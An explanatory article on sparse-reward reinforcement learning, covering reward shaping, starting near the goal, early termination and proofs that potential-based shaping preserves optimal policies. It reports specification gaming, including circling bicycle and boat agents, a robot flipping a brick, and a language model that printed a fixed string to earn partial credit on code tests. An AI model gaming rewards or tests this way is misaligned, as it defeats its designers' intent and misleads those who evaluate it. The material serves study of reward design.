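# Reward shaping, starting near the goal and early termination in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards

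## Why learning stalls when reward is rare

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation, and the environment returns numbers called rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes the task as learning which sequences of actions bring the most total reward.

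A sparse reward is zero except on rare events, usually success. Designers like sparse rewards because they are easy to specify correctly. For example, a robot might be rewarded only when it opens a drawer. But an agent that never succeeds gets zero reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping, starting the agent near its goal and early termination are three ways to address this problem. All three change the task during training, so the trained agent may not do what the designers wanted in the original task.

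### A corridor with 20 junctions

For example, an agent might have to get through a corridor with 20 junctions in a row. At each junction it can go left or right. One choice leads onward, and the other leads into a side room with no way back. The exit is beyond the last junction, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and no reward for anything else. After 20 steps the run ends, and the agent starts again at the first junction.

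Each junction is a *state*, as is the side room, and left and right are the *actions*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, in general a probability for each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

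G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and an *optimal policy* is one that earns the highest expected return. In the corridor, an optimal policy makes the right choice at all 20 junctions, and with γ = 0.99 its return from the first junction is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. For an agent that tosses a coin at every junction, the value is 1/2 at the last junction, just under 1/4 at the one before it, and less than a millionth at the first.

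Theorists call this task the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version in which a wrong action ends the episode immediately, and points out that random choices yield no information about the correct sequence unless all of them are correct. If the correct turn were right at every junction, a neural network could learn to always go right and solve the whole corridor at once, as *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) notes. The corridor's designer should therefore pick the correct side of each junction at random, once, before training begins.

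A coin-tossing agent gets through the corridor with probability 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. It needs about a million episodes on average to see its first reward, and has a 39% chance of seeing none in the first million. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, it needs about 3.1 million episodes. Each extra junction doubles the number of episodes needed, so a corridor of 40 junctions would take about a trillion on average. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) makes the same calculation for a chain of any length and argues that this toy problem is quite representative of sparse-reward tasks in general.

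### Why an episode without reward changes nothing

One might hope that a million failures would at least teach the agent something about failing. For the simplest learning rules they do not.

Policy-gradient methods store the policy as a set of adjustable parameters θ, and after each batch of episodes move θ in the direction that should raise the return. *Action Guidance* (2020) gives the standard estimate of that direction, which for a single episode is

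g = Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · G_t

The gradient term is the change in θ that would make the action just taken more probable, and its weight is G_t, the return that followed the action. If every reward in the episode is zero, every G_t is zero, so the sum is zero and the parameters don't change. The agent then starts the next episode with the same random policy.

Other methods keep a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, set out a common update, with α as the learning rate and s′ and a′ as the next state and action:

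Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Put in a reward of zero and a table full of zeros, and the bracket is zero. The table stays at zero until the agent first walks out of the exit. (A table that starts with high values does move, because each unrewarded try lowers the entry for the action tried and makes the untried one look better. That is already a way of exploring.)

The usual sources of randomness in these algorithms don't help either. Catacora Ocana and colleagues explain that when a learner has received only zeros, the expected return is flat, and simple exploration rules then amount to choosing all actions evenly, which had already failed to find a reward. Their example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which DQN, a well-known deep learning agent from 2015, never scored above zero during training, although it did very well at several other Atari games.

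Penalising failure instead of rewarding success does not solve the problem, because the agent needs returns that differ between episodes, and subtracting a constant from every return adds no difference. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a chain of this kind, where the wrong action incurs a penalty of 1 and reaching the end incurs none. In the corridor, this subtracts 1 from every return, so each failed episode now changes the policy. At the first junction, half of all episodes take the wrong turn, and the penalty pushes the policy towards the correct one. The other half take the correct turn, but almost all of them fail further on, and the penalty pushes the policy away from that turn just as hard. The two pushes cancel except for about one part in half a million, so the average update is the same as before, but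 much noisier.

Learning can stall even when the policy gradient is computed exactly, with full knowledge of the environment. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) observe that a policy that reaches no rewarding state has a gradient of zero, however bad it is. They also study a chain of states with four actions each, where random exploration gives sampled gradients of zero. Even the exact gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain if the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state. A tiny gradient could therefore come from a nearly perfect policy or from one that has hardly ever been near a reward.

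### Finding the reward, and knowing what earned it

When reward is rare, the agent faces two separate difficulties. It must come across a reward at all, and it must then work out which of its actions were responsible, a problem known as credit assignment. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) treat finding the goal for the first time as a search problem, distinct from learning good behaviour everywhere once the agent has found it.

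In the corridor, discovery is by far the greater difficulty for a policy-gradient learner, because learning speeds up sharply after the first reward. Suppose each junction has its own parameter, which a logistic function turns into the probability of the right choice. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, one success raises all 20 probabilities from 0.50 to 0.62. This raises the chance of another success from one in a million to about one in 13,000, and the next success raises it to roughly one in 1,000.

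The value table passes credit back more slowly. The first success changes only the entry for the last junction, because the update at each earlier step used the value of the next junction, which was still zero. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher entry and chooses at random when they are equal. To raise the entry for the 19th junction, it must reach the last junction again, which takes about 524,000 episodes. To raise the entry for the 18th, it must reach the 19th again, which takes half as many, and so on. In total, it takes about 2.1 million episodes for the first junction to get a positive entry. Half of those are spent finding the first reward, and the rest are spent passing credit back one junction at a time.

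Credit assignment is harder in real tasks than in the corridor. There, every action in a successful trip was necessary, but a robot that finally opens a drawer has also made hundreds of irrelevant movements, and the return from a single episode doesn't show which movements helped. The first reward an agent finds may also not be the largest. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests its agents on a task with two combination locks, one with a reward of 0.25 at the end and the other with a reward of 1.0. An agent can learn to collect the smaller reward reliably and never discover the larger one.

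The corridor is hard only for some learning methods. An agent that remembered which turns had led to a side room would fail at most 20 times, once per junction, before walking straight through. Agarwal and colleagues say that their result applies to policy-gradient and similar methods, and that algorithms which explore systematically can solve such chains in a polynomial number of steps. Remembering every turn is feasible with 20 junctions, but much less so when each state is a screen of pixels or a page of text. Researchers have tried to address the problem in larger worlds with exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and hindsight relabelling, which treats the place where a failed episode ended as though it had been the goal.

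### Changing the reward, the start or the end

The remedies that follow take another route and leave the agent's way of exploring much as it was. They change the task. What an agent maximises in training is an expected return, which one can write as

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^{T−1}R_T], with the first state s₀ drawn from ρ

In this formula, the designer can change the rewards R, the distribution ρ of starting states, and the step T at which the episode ends.

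Changing R in the corridor could mean giving the agent a small reward for every junction it passes, so that a run that fails at the sixth junction scores better than one that fails at the second. Changing ρ could mean starting the agent at the last junction, where even random choices earn the reward half the time, and moving the start back as it improves. Changing T could mean ending the episode at the first wrong turn instead of letting the agent sit in a side room until step 20. This doesn't change the odds of success in any one episode, but it shortens the average random episode from 20 steps to 2, so finding the first reward takes about 2 million steps instead of 21 million.

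The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner compared the trainer to a sculptor working clay. To teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer first rewards any movement, then only turning towards the cupboard, then only stepping closer, and finally only movements that bring the nose near the handle. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, this was the word's first appearance in print, and Skinner had first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl. Harutyunyan and colleagues tell the story with a lever-pressing rat, but by Peterson's account Skinner's rats of the 1930s learned from an automatic apparatus, without hand-shaping. Robot researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. In *Robot shaping* (1994), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used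 reinforcement learning to "shape" the behaviour of simulated and real robots. The term later spread to several techniques, including gradually making a task harder and adding extra rewards. Below, a *shaping reward* always means a reward added to the original one during training to guide learning.

### What designers intend, what training scores and what the agent learns

Once a designer has changed the task, "the objective" can mean two things. The *intended objective* is what the designers want the agent to achieve. In the corridor, this is reaching the exit from the first junction. The original reward and the real starting point represent this objective, though in practice even the original reward may capture it imperfectly. The *training objective* is what the set-up scores after any change to rewards, starts or endings.

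Extra rewards can change the training objective so that an agent does well at it without doing what was intended. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Some extra rewards don't have this effect. One family, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

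The *learned goal* is what the trained system's behaviour aims at, including in situations unlike its training. Suppose a green lamp hangs over the exit in every training episode. An agent that heads for the exit and one that heads for the lamp will earn identical rewards, with or without shaping, so training scores can't distinguish them. If we then move the lamp to a side room, the second agent will follow it there. A proof that a shaping reward preserves the best policy is therefore a result about the training objective, and doesn't establish which of these two agents the training will produce.

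## Flattened rewards: paying for partial progress

If the designer of the 20-junction corridor adds a bonus of 0.05 for every junction the agent passes, an agent that keeps a value table learns from its first correct turn, because that turn earns a reward immediately. It guesses wrong once per junction on average, so it fails about 20 times, instead of about a million, before it first reaches the exit.

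The designer has flattened the reward by replacing a single jump at success with a series of smaller steps for partial achievements. Researchers more often speak of dense rewards, shaped rewards or partial credit, as "flattened" is not a standard technical term.

The corridor is an easy case because an agent can collect the bonuses only by moving towards the exit. In many other tasks, an agent can collect bonuses in ways that don't lead to the goal.

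### Distance, tolerance, milestones and partial credit

Where the goal is a place or a position, the designer can pay the agent for ending up close to it. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, start from tasks that count as solved when the final state s lies within a distance δ of the goal g. The sparse reward is 1 inside that radius and 0 outside. The distance reward replaces the 0 with a penalty:

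r(s) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and −d(s, g) otherwise

Here d is the distance to the goal. An episode that ends 2 metres away now scores better than one that ends 3 metres away, although both have failed.

The designer can also adjust the radius δ. Suppose a robot hand stops at a random point on a table one metre square, with the target in the middle. It lands within 2 centimetres of the target about once in 800 tries, and within 20 centimetres about once in 8. Training can therefore begin with a large δ and shrink it as the agent improves. When δ is 20 centimetres, an agent that always stops 15 centimetres short earns the full reward, so the training objective matches the intended one only once δ reaches its final value.

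Milestone bonuses suit tasks with several stages. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. At each time step, the arm could receive a reward of 0.125 if its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 if it held the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, or 1 if the bricks were stacked. Two smooth terms rewarded progress between these milestones, one for approaching the first brick and one for carrying it towards the second.

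The researchers then compared different combinations of reward terms. With the reward for stacking alone, the agents learned nothing. With a bonus for grasping, they learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a bonus for reaching the brick made this much faster, but they still learned only to grasp. They learned to stack only with the full set of terms, including the one for carrying the brick, which took fewer than 10 million time steps. Each milestone had to be close enough to the previous one for the agent to reach it by chance.

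Programming tasks allow partial credit because a program can pass some of its tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a finer scale for programs written by a language model. A program scores 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. From there the score rises to 1 in proportion to the tests passed. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents that write whole machine-learning programs. A second copy of the language model inserts print statements into the agent's code at stages such as loading the data and training the model. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each inserted statement that prints adds 0.1.

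### Compressing large rewards

Flattening a reward can also mean shrinking large rewards relative to small ones, which designers usually do for numerical reasons. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*, and one learning rate can hardly suit both. DQN therefore clips every reward to between −1 and +1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes other agents that apply a squashing function, similar in effect to a logarithm, to their value estimates.

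Compressing rewards can change which option an agent prefers. An agent might have to choose between a certain reward of 20 and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. The coin toss is worth 50 on average, so an agent that maximises the original reward takes it. After clipping, the agent prefers the certain option, which is worth 1, to the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 on average. The agent also prefers the certain option if the designer replaces each reward x with the natural logarithm of 1 + x, which makes the certain option worth 3.0 and the coin toss 2.3 on average.

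Clipping also makes three rewards of 1 worth more than a single reward of 100. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that an agent trained this way maximises how often it receives rewards, rather than their sum. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that clipping makes some games, such as *Bowling* and *Skiing*, impossible to solve. Clipping works well on many other games because they happen to be designed so that collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy. Neither method helps an agent that has never found a reward, since both leave a reward of zero unchanged.

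### Ten software tests

Rewarding partial progress also changes trade-offs. Suppose a language model writes programs, and each program faces ten tests. Policy A always passes nine of them, perhaps because it ignores an awkward special case. Policy B passes all ten 80% of the time and none the rest of the time.

| Reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 for passing all ten, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

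Policy A scores higher under partial credit, and policy B scores higher under the all-or-nothing reward. A may be the better policy if the tests check ten independent features and users would be glad to have nine, but if any fault makes a program useless, A never produces a usable one.

A natural compromise is to mix the two rewards. If partial credit has weight w and the all-or-nothing reward has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.9w and B still scores 0.8, so B scores higher as long as w is below 8/9. But early in training, a policy of type B might produce a correct program only 1% of the time, and A then scores higher once w exceeds about 0.011. Partial credit therefore favours A most when complete successes are rare, which is also when designers have most reason to use it.

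*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared all-or-nothing reward with partial credit in a controlled experiment. Three language models of 4 to 7 billion parameters were each trained on programming problems for 768 updates. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the training method raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. When all 16 programs fail at least one test, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for the whole group and the model learns nothing from that problem, but partial credit usually still gives the programs different scores.

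In the main comparison, the model learned faster at first with partial credit, but the advantage faded. By the end of training, it solved 40.9% of the test problems in a single attempt with partial credit and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts at each problem, it did better with the all-or-nothing reward, solving 57.6% against 55.6%. Another model did worse with partial credit even on single attempts, at 44.2% against 46.4%. The two versions of the model in the main comparison could also solve nearly the same training problems. Of 3,521 problems, there were only 97 that one version could solve and the other could not.

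The researchers found that partial credit did provide extra information, since 77.5% of the groups with any difference in reward contained at least three different scores. Their explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude program that tries every possibility, or one that exploits the particular tests, can pass most of them, while a nearly correct program with one small mistake may pass few. When no program in a group is fully correct, the updates from the partly correct ones point in different directions and tend to cancel.

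Tests also differ in difficulty, so a plain count of passed tests can be misleading. *Beyond Binary* (2026) therefore gives each test its own weight. Li and colleagues also tried weights based on difficulty, but these did no better than the all-or-nothing reward, scoring 40.4% on single attempts.

Partial credit can also seriously harm training. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a language model learned to write Lua programs. It received a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. The total reward from wrong answers grew faster than the total from correct programs. The model often labeled its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than the comparison model. Such a program would score at least 0.6 on the scale in *SecureCodeRL*.

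### A bicycle, a boat and a brick

Specification gaming occurs when an agent earns high reward as written but fails to do what the designers intended. In each of three well-known cases, a particular reward term caused the problem.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they paid the agent whenever it made progress towards the goal. As a set of online notes, *reward shaping* (2021), explains, riding away from the goal cost nothing. One can write such a term as

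F = max(0, d − d′)

where d is the distance to the goal before a step and d′ the distance after it. Consider a circle 60 metres across. On each lap the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to the goal, which pays, and then 60 metres further away, which is free. A straight ride pays for the distance to the goal once, whereas the circle pays again on every lap. The agent duly rode in circles near its starting point. If riding away had cost as much as riding closer earned, every lap would have summed to zero, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

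OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

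OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points for targets as a badly designed shaping reward, but they were part of the game's score, and OpenAI had added nothing to it. The original reward was already a poor stand-in for the intended objective, so removing added bonuses would not have helped.

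The brick comes from the stacking experiments of Popov and colleagues. They based the grasping bonus on the height of the first brick, reasoning that a brick well above the table must be in the robot's grip. In one version of the reward, they measured this height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. The agent learned to raise the bottom face by turning the brick upside down instead of picking it up. A reward for the height of the top face would not have had this loophole, though it might have had others.

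Krakovna and colleagues add that better learning algorithms can make such mistakes more harmful. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole and may instead learn something closer to what the designer wanted. A reward that has worked for years can therefore fail when a stronger algorithm finds the loophole.

Popov and colleagues saw another failure with a different cause. Some agents picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because letting go ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. With the published values and no discounting, an agent that holds the brick for 100 steps gets a total reward of 25, while one that spends 10 unrewarded steps stacking it and leaves it there for the other 90 gets 90. Stacking was still the better policy, but the agents didn't find it because nearly every first attempt at letting go would have reduced their reward.

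### Walls between the agent and the goal

An agent like this is at a local optimum, where every small change to its policy lowers the reward although a much better policy exists. Distance rewards often create local optima. Trott and colleagues note that their distance reward has the same best final state as the sparse reward, since only reaching the goal earns 1. But if a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the closest point on the near side of the wall is a local optimum, because the agent must first move away from the goal and get a lower reward before it can get around the wall.

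In a two-dimensional maze, an agent trained on the distance reward with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, learned to run into a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five training runs. Methods that used only the sparse reward did slightly better. Hindsight relabelling and a curiosity bonus each succeeded in one run out of five.

This kind of failure can also happen without a wall. In another task, the agent moved over a grid of 13 by 13 pixels and had to switch pixels on to reproduce a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. Early in training, the agent switched pixels almost at random, and most of those switches added an error. It therefore learned not to switch any pixels and made no further progress. In a building task in *Minecraft*, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes for the same reason.

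Their remedy, called Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes from the same start towards the same goal and uses the end point of each as a place for the other to avoid. If an episode fails at state s and the other one ended at ḡ, its reward is

r′(s) = min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

The second distance offsets part of the penalty for being far from the goal. If most episodes end at the wall, an episode that ends somewhere else gains from its distance to the wall. The method also usually leaves the closer of the two episodes out of the update unless it reached the goal, so that the agent doesn't settle at the wall. Successful episodes still earn 1, and as the agent learns to succeed, the reward becomes sparse again. With this change, PPO found the goal in all five runs. But in a long U-shaped maze, where almost every point on the way to the goal scores worse than the dead end, the method worked only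 with a carefully chosen setting for when to include the closer episode.

### Rewards written by language models

Distance rewards and milestones take care to design, so researchers have asked language models to write them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave the model a description of a task and had it write a reward function as a short Python program. A PPO agent then trained on that reward for 3,000 episodes. In a second version, the agent first completed a 500-episode trial. The language model received the results and warnings about likely faults, and revised its program up to three times. The researchers repeated each condition with ten random seeds.

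Most of the tasks were small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table shows how often the agents succeeded in their last 100 training episodes.

| Task | Sparse reward only | First draft by the model | Revised by the model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
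| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Extra rewards helped greatly in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the agent has to do several things in order and almost never succeeds by chance. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent found the goal fairly often without help, and every kind of extra reward lowered the average, though the hand-written one lowered it only slightly in LavaGap.

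The first drafts were also very uneven, and their success rate on DoorKey had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find the source, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five reward programs and five random seeds. They attributed 96% of the variation to the choice of reward program, though with only 25 runs the plausible range was 66% to 100%. One of the bad programs repeated the bicycle's mistake from 28 years earlier by giving a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps in any direction earned a total of 1, so the agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time.

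The gain from revision is less certain than it appears in the table, because the revising model also received a list of common mistakes that the first-draft model had not seen. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same instructions, Haiku's first drafts on DoorKey reached 79.2% and its revised programs 94.6%. On KeyCorridor, revision lowered the average from 52.1% to 46.5%. Across three language models and both tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Better instructions probably account for much of the improvement in the table. Longer training doesn't explain it, since agents with only the sparse reward reached 4.7% on DoorKey after 4,500 episodes.

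One of the automatic warnings flagged possible gaming whenever the shaped reward was high and the success rate was below 20%. That rule makes sense in a grid world, but the researchers also tried it on simulated running robots, for which they had not defined success. The success rate was always zero, so the warning appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of its reward. A designer needs a separate measure of the intended objective to detect that a shaping reward has gone wrong.

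### Changing the reward partway through training

An obvious repair is to pay the extra reward only while the agent needs it. The training reward becomes R + λF, where R is the original reward, F is the extra one, and λ falls from 1 to 0 during training. By the end, the training objective is the original one again. Circling no longer pays, and neither does passing nine tests out of ten. (An agent might still go on pursuing the milestones for their own sake, but that is a question about its learned goal.)

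However, the agent starts the last phase with whatever policy it has learned by then. Suppose that is policy A from the ten-test example. Once λ reaches zero, every program the agent writes earns nothing, so learning stalls and the agent stays with A, even though the new reward doesn't favour it. Fading out the extra reward can only work if the agent already succeeds now and then under the original one.

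Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, compared four schedules: sparse reward throughout, dense reward throughout, dense then sparse, and sparse then dense. The dense reward added a potential-based term for getting closer to the goal, so in principle it left the best policy unchanged. In the last two schedules, the reward switched about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of the way through training. They averaged results over at least six runs.

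In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, agents with the dense reward throughout scored 64.2. Agents that started with the dense reward and then lost it scored 0.0 at all three switching times tested, as did agents with the sparse reward throughout. The extra reward didn't change the best policy, so the agents that lost it probably failed because they couldn't yet do without it. Even the latest switch came only a quarter of the way through training, so the experiment provides little evidence about withdrawing the reward once the agent is competent.

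Agents did best in the opposite order, scoring 94.2 on the arm task when they began with the sparse reward and switched to the dense one a quarter of the way through training. Park and colleagues compare this to an experiment by the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats that first explored a maze without food later outperformed rats that had found food there from the start. On this account, early guidance narrows what an agent tries, and starting without it gives the agent broader experience to build on. In a maze that resembled a playroom, agents on this schedule explored more widely than those given the dense reward throughout. They also scored higher at all three switching times, between 21.9 and 25.8 compared with 18.9 for the dense reward.

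The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On the arm task, the two earlier switches gave 65.5 and 65.7, about the same as the dense reward throughout. In a spacecraft-landing game, the best switching time gave 168.9, compared with 142.5 for the sparse reward throughout, but another gave 63.4, with a standard deviation of 161. Picking the best of three switching times after seeing the results makes the schedule look more reliable than it is.

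Robot designers face a related problem when they also want a robot to move smoothly and save energy. If the penalties for jerky movement apply from the start, the agent may learn to stand still. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, first trained robots on the task reward alone, including any shaping terms, and then phased in the penalties. Averaged over three random seeds, success rose from 62.1% to 97.6% in one set of simulated manipulation tasks and from 52.4% to 65.8% for a mobile robot. Because the penalties are part of what the designers want, training ends with the full intended objective and no term has to be faded out.

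Li and colleagues tested fading in a language model. They used partial credit for the first 256 of 768 updates and the all-or-nothing reward after that. The trained model solved 40.6% of the test problems in a single attempt and 57.8% within 16 attempts, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% for a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Switching avoided the loss that permanent partial credit had caused over 16 attempts, but it was no better than never using partial credit. The model could already solve many of the problems when training began, so the experiment doesn't show how fading would affect a model that starts with no successes.

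The timing of a switch can depend on the robot's performance instead of a fixed schedule. Freitag and colleagues start their second phase automatically, when the task reward has risen well above that of a random policy and then levelled off. They also store the task reward and the penalties separately for every step, so that they can recalculate the total for old experience when the weights change. They found this reuse critical for stable training. A designer who fades out a shaping reward could do the same if the learning method can reuse old experience. The trigger would have to be the success rate under the original reward, because the shaped reward can also level off while a bicycle is going round in circles.

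## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to add rewards without paying an agent to go in circles, as the bicycle agent did. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and adds the following reward to each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ignoring the discount, a step to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and the step back incurs an equal penalty. Ng and colleagues proved that a task with the reward R + F has the same optimal policies as the task with the reward R alone, whatever potentials the designer chooses. They also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

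### A loop that pays and a loop that costs

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example without discounting. Four positions lie in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward step between positions, a forward step gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and repeating this forever yields more reward than reaching the goal.

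Suppose the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A forward step earns the same bonus as before, but a backward step now brings an extra penalty of 3.

| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward step | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Backward step | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| From the first position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

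With potentials, the loop costs 2, exactly as it did under the original reward.

### Two proofs

The first proof adds up the shaping rewards along an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Almost all the shaping terms cancel in the discounted return. The agent receives γΦ(s₁) when it arrives at s₁ and loses Φ(s₁) when it leaves one step later, which is also worth γΦ(s₁) after discounting. The same happens at every state except the first and the last. If the task continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

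Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, relate this result to physics, where the energy needed to move against a force such as gravity depends only on the start and end points, not the path.

In the 20-junction corridor, the designer could set the potential to 0.05 for each junction passed, and to 0 in the side rooms and at the exit. Without discounting, an agent that takes the wrong turn at the sixth junction has collected 0.25 and loses it all on entering the side room. An agent that gets through collects 0.95 over the first 19 junctions and receives 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 on the last step. The totals are 0 and 1, as under the original reward. Shaping has only moved some of the reward to earlier steps.

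The factor γ in the formula is essential in discounted tasks. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent in effect receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s) for each step after the first that it spends in a state s. With γ = 0.99, a state with a potential of 100 gives an extra reward of 1 per step, and the agent may prefer to stay there.

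The second proof uses the optimal action values Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_{a′}(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The potential Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

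Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max_{a′} Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1, it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values for that task. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

### Other reward changes that keep the best policy

Ng and colleagues also showed the converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environment, unless one makes further assumptions. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment. The plain bonus of 0.05 per junction from the previous section isn't potential-based, because an agent that fails keeps what it has earned, yet the best policy in the corridor is still to reach the exit. The bonus would change the best policy if the agent could also turn back and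 there were no time limit. With γ = 0.99, walking back and forth past one junction would then be worth about 2.5, and going straight to the exit only about 1.7.

The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so any state might lead to any other. In practice, a designer often knows that some transitions are impossible, such as a robot jumping across the room. Jenner and colleagues proved that even then, potential-based shaping is the only added reward that is safe in every environment consistent with what the designer knows. One of their examples of such partial knowledge is a grid with walls in unknown places. Their proof requires that whenever two different next states are possible from a state, different actions could lead to them.

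A designer who knows the environment fully has more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the reward changes that keep the optimal policies of a given task. One can multiply every reward by the same positive number. One can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same, for example by paying 5 for either side of a coin instead of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. In general, a new reward R′ keeps the same optimal actions if there is a function Ψ such that

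E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. To use this condition, the designer must already know which actions are optimal. Potential-based shaping doesn't require that knowledge, which makes it useful for training.

The earlier coin toss for 100 showed that clipping rewards or taking their logarithms can change the best policy, even though neither reverses the order of two rewards.

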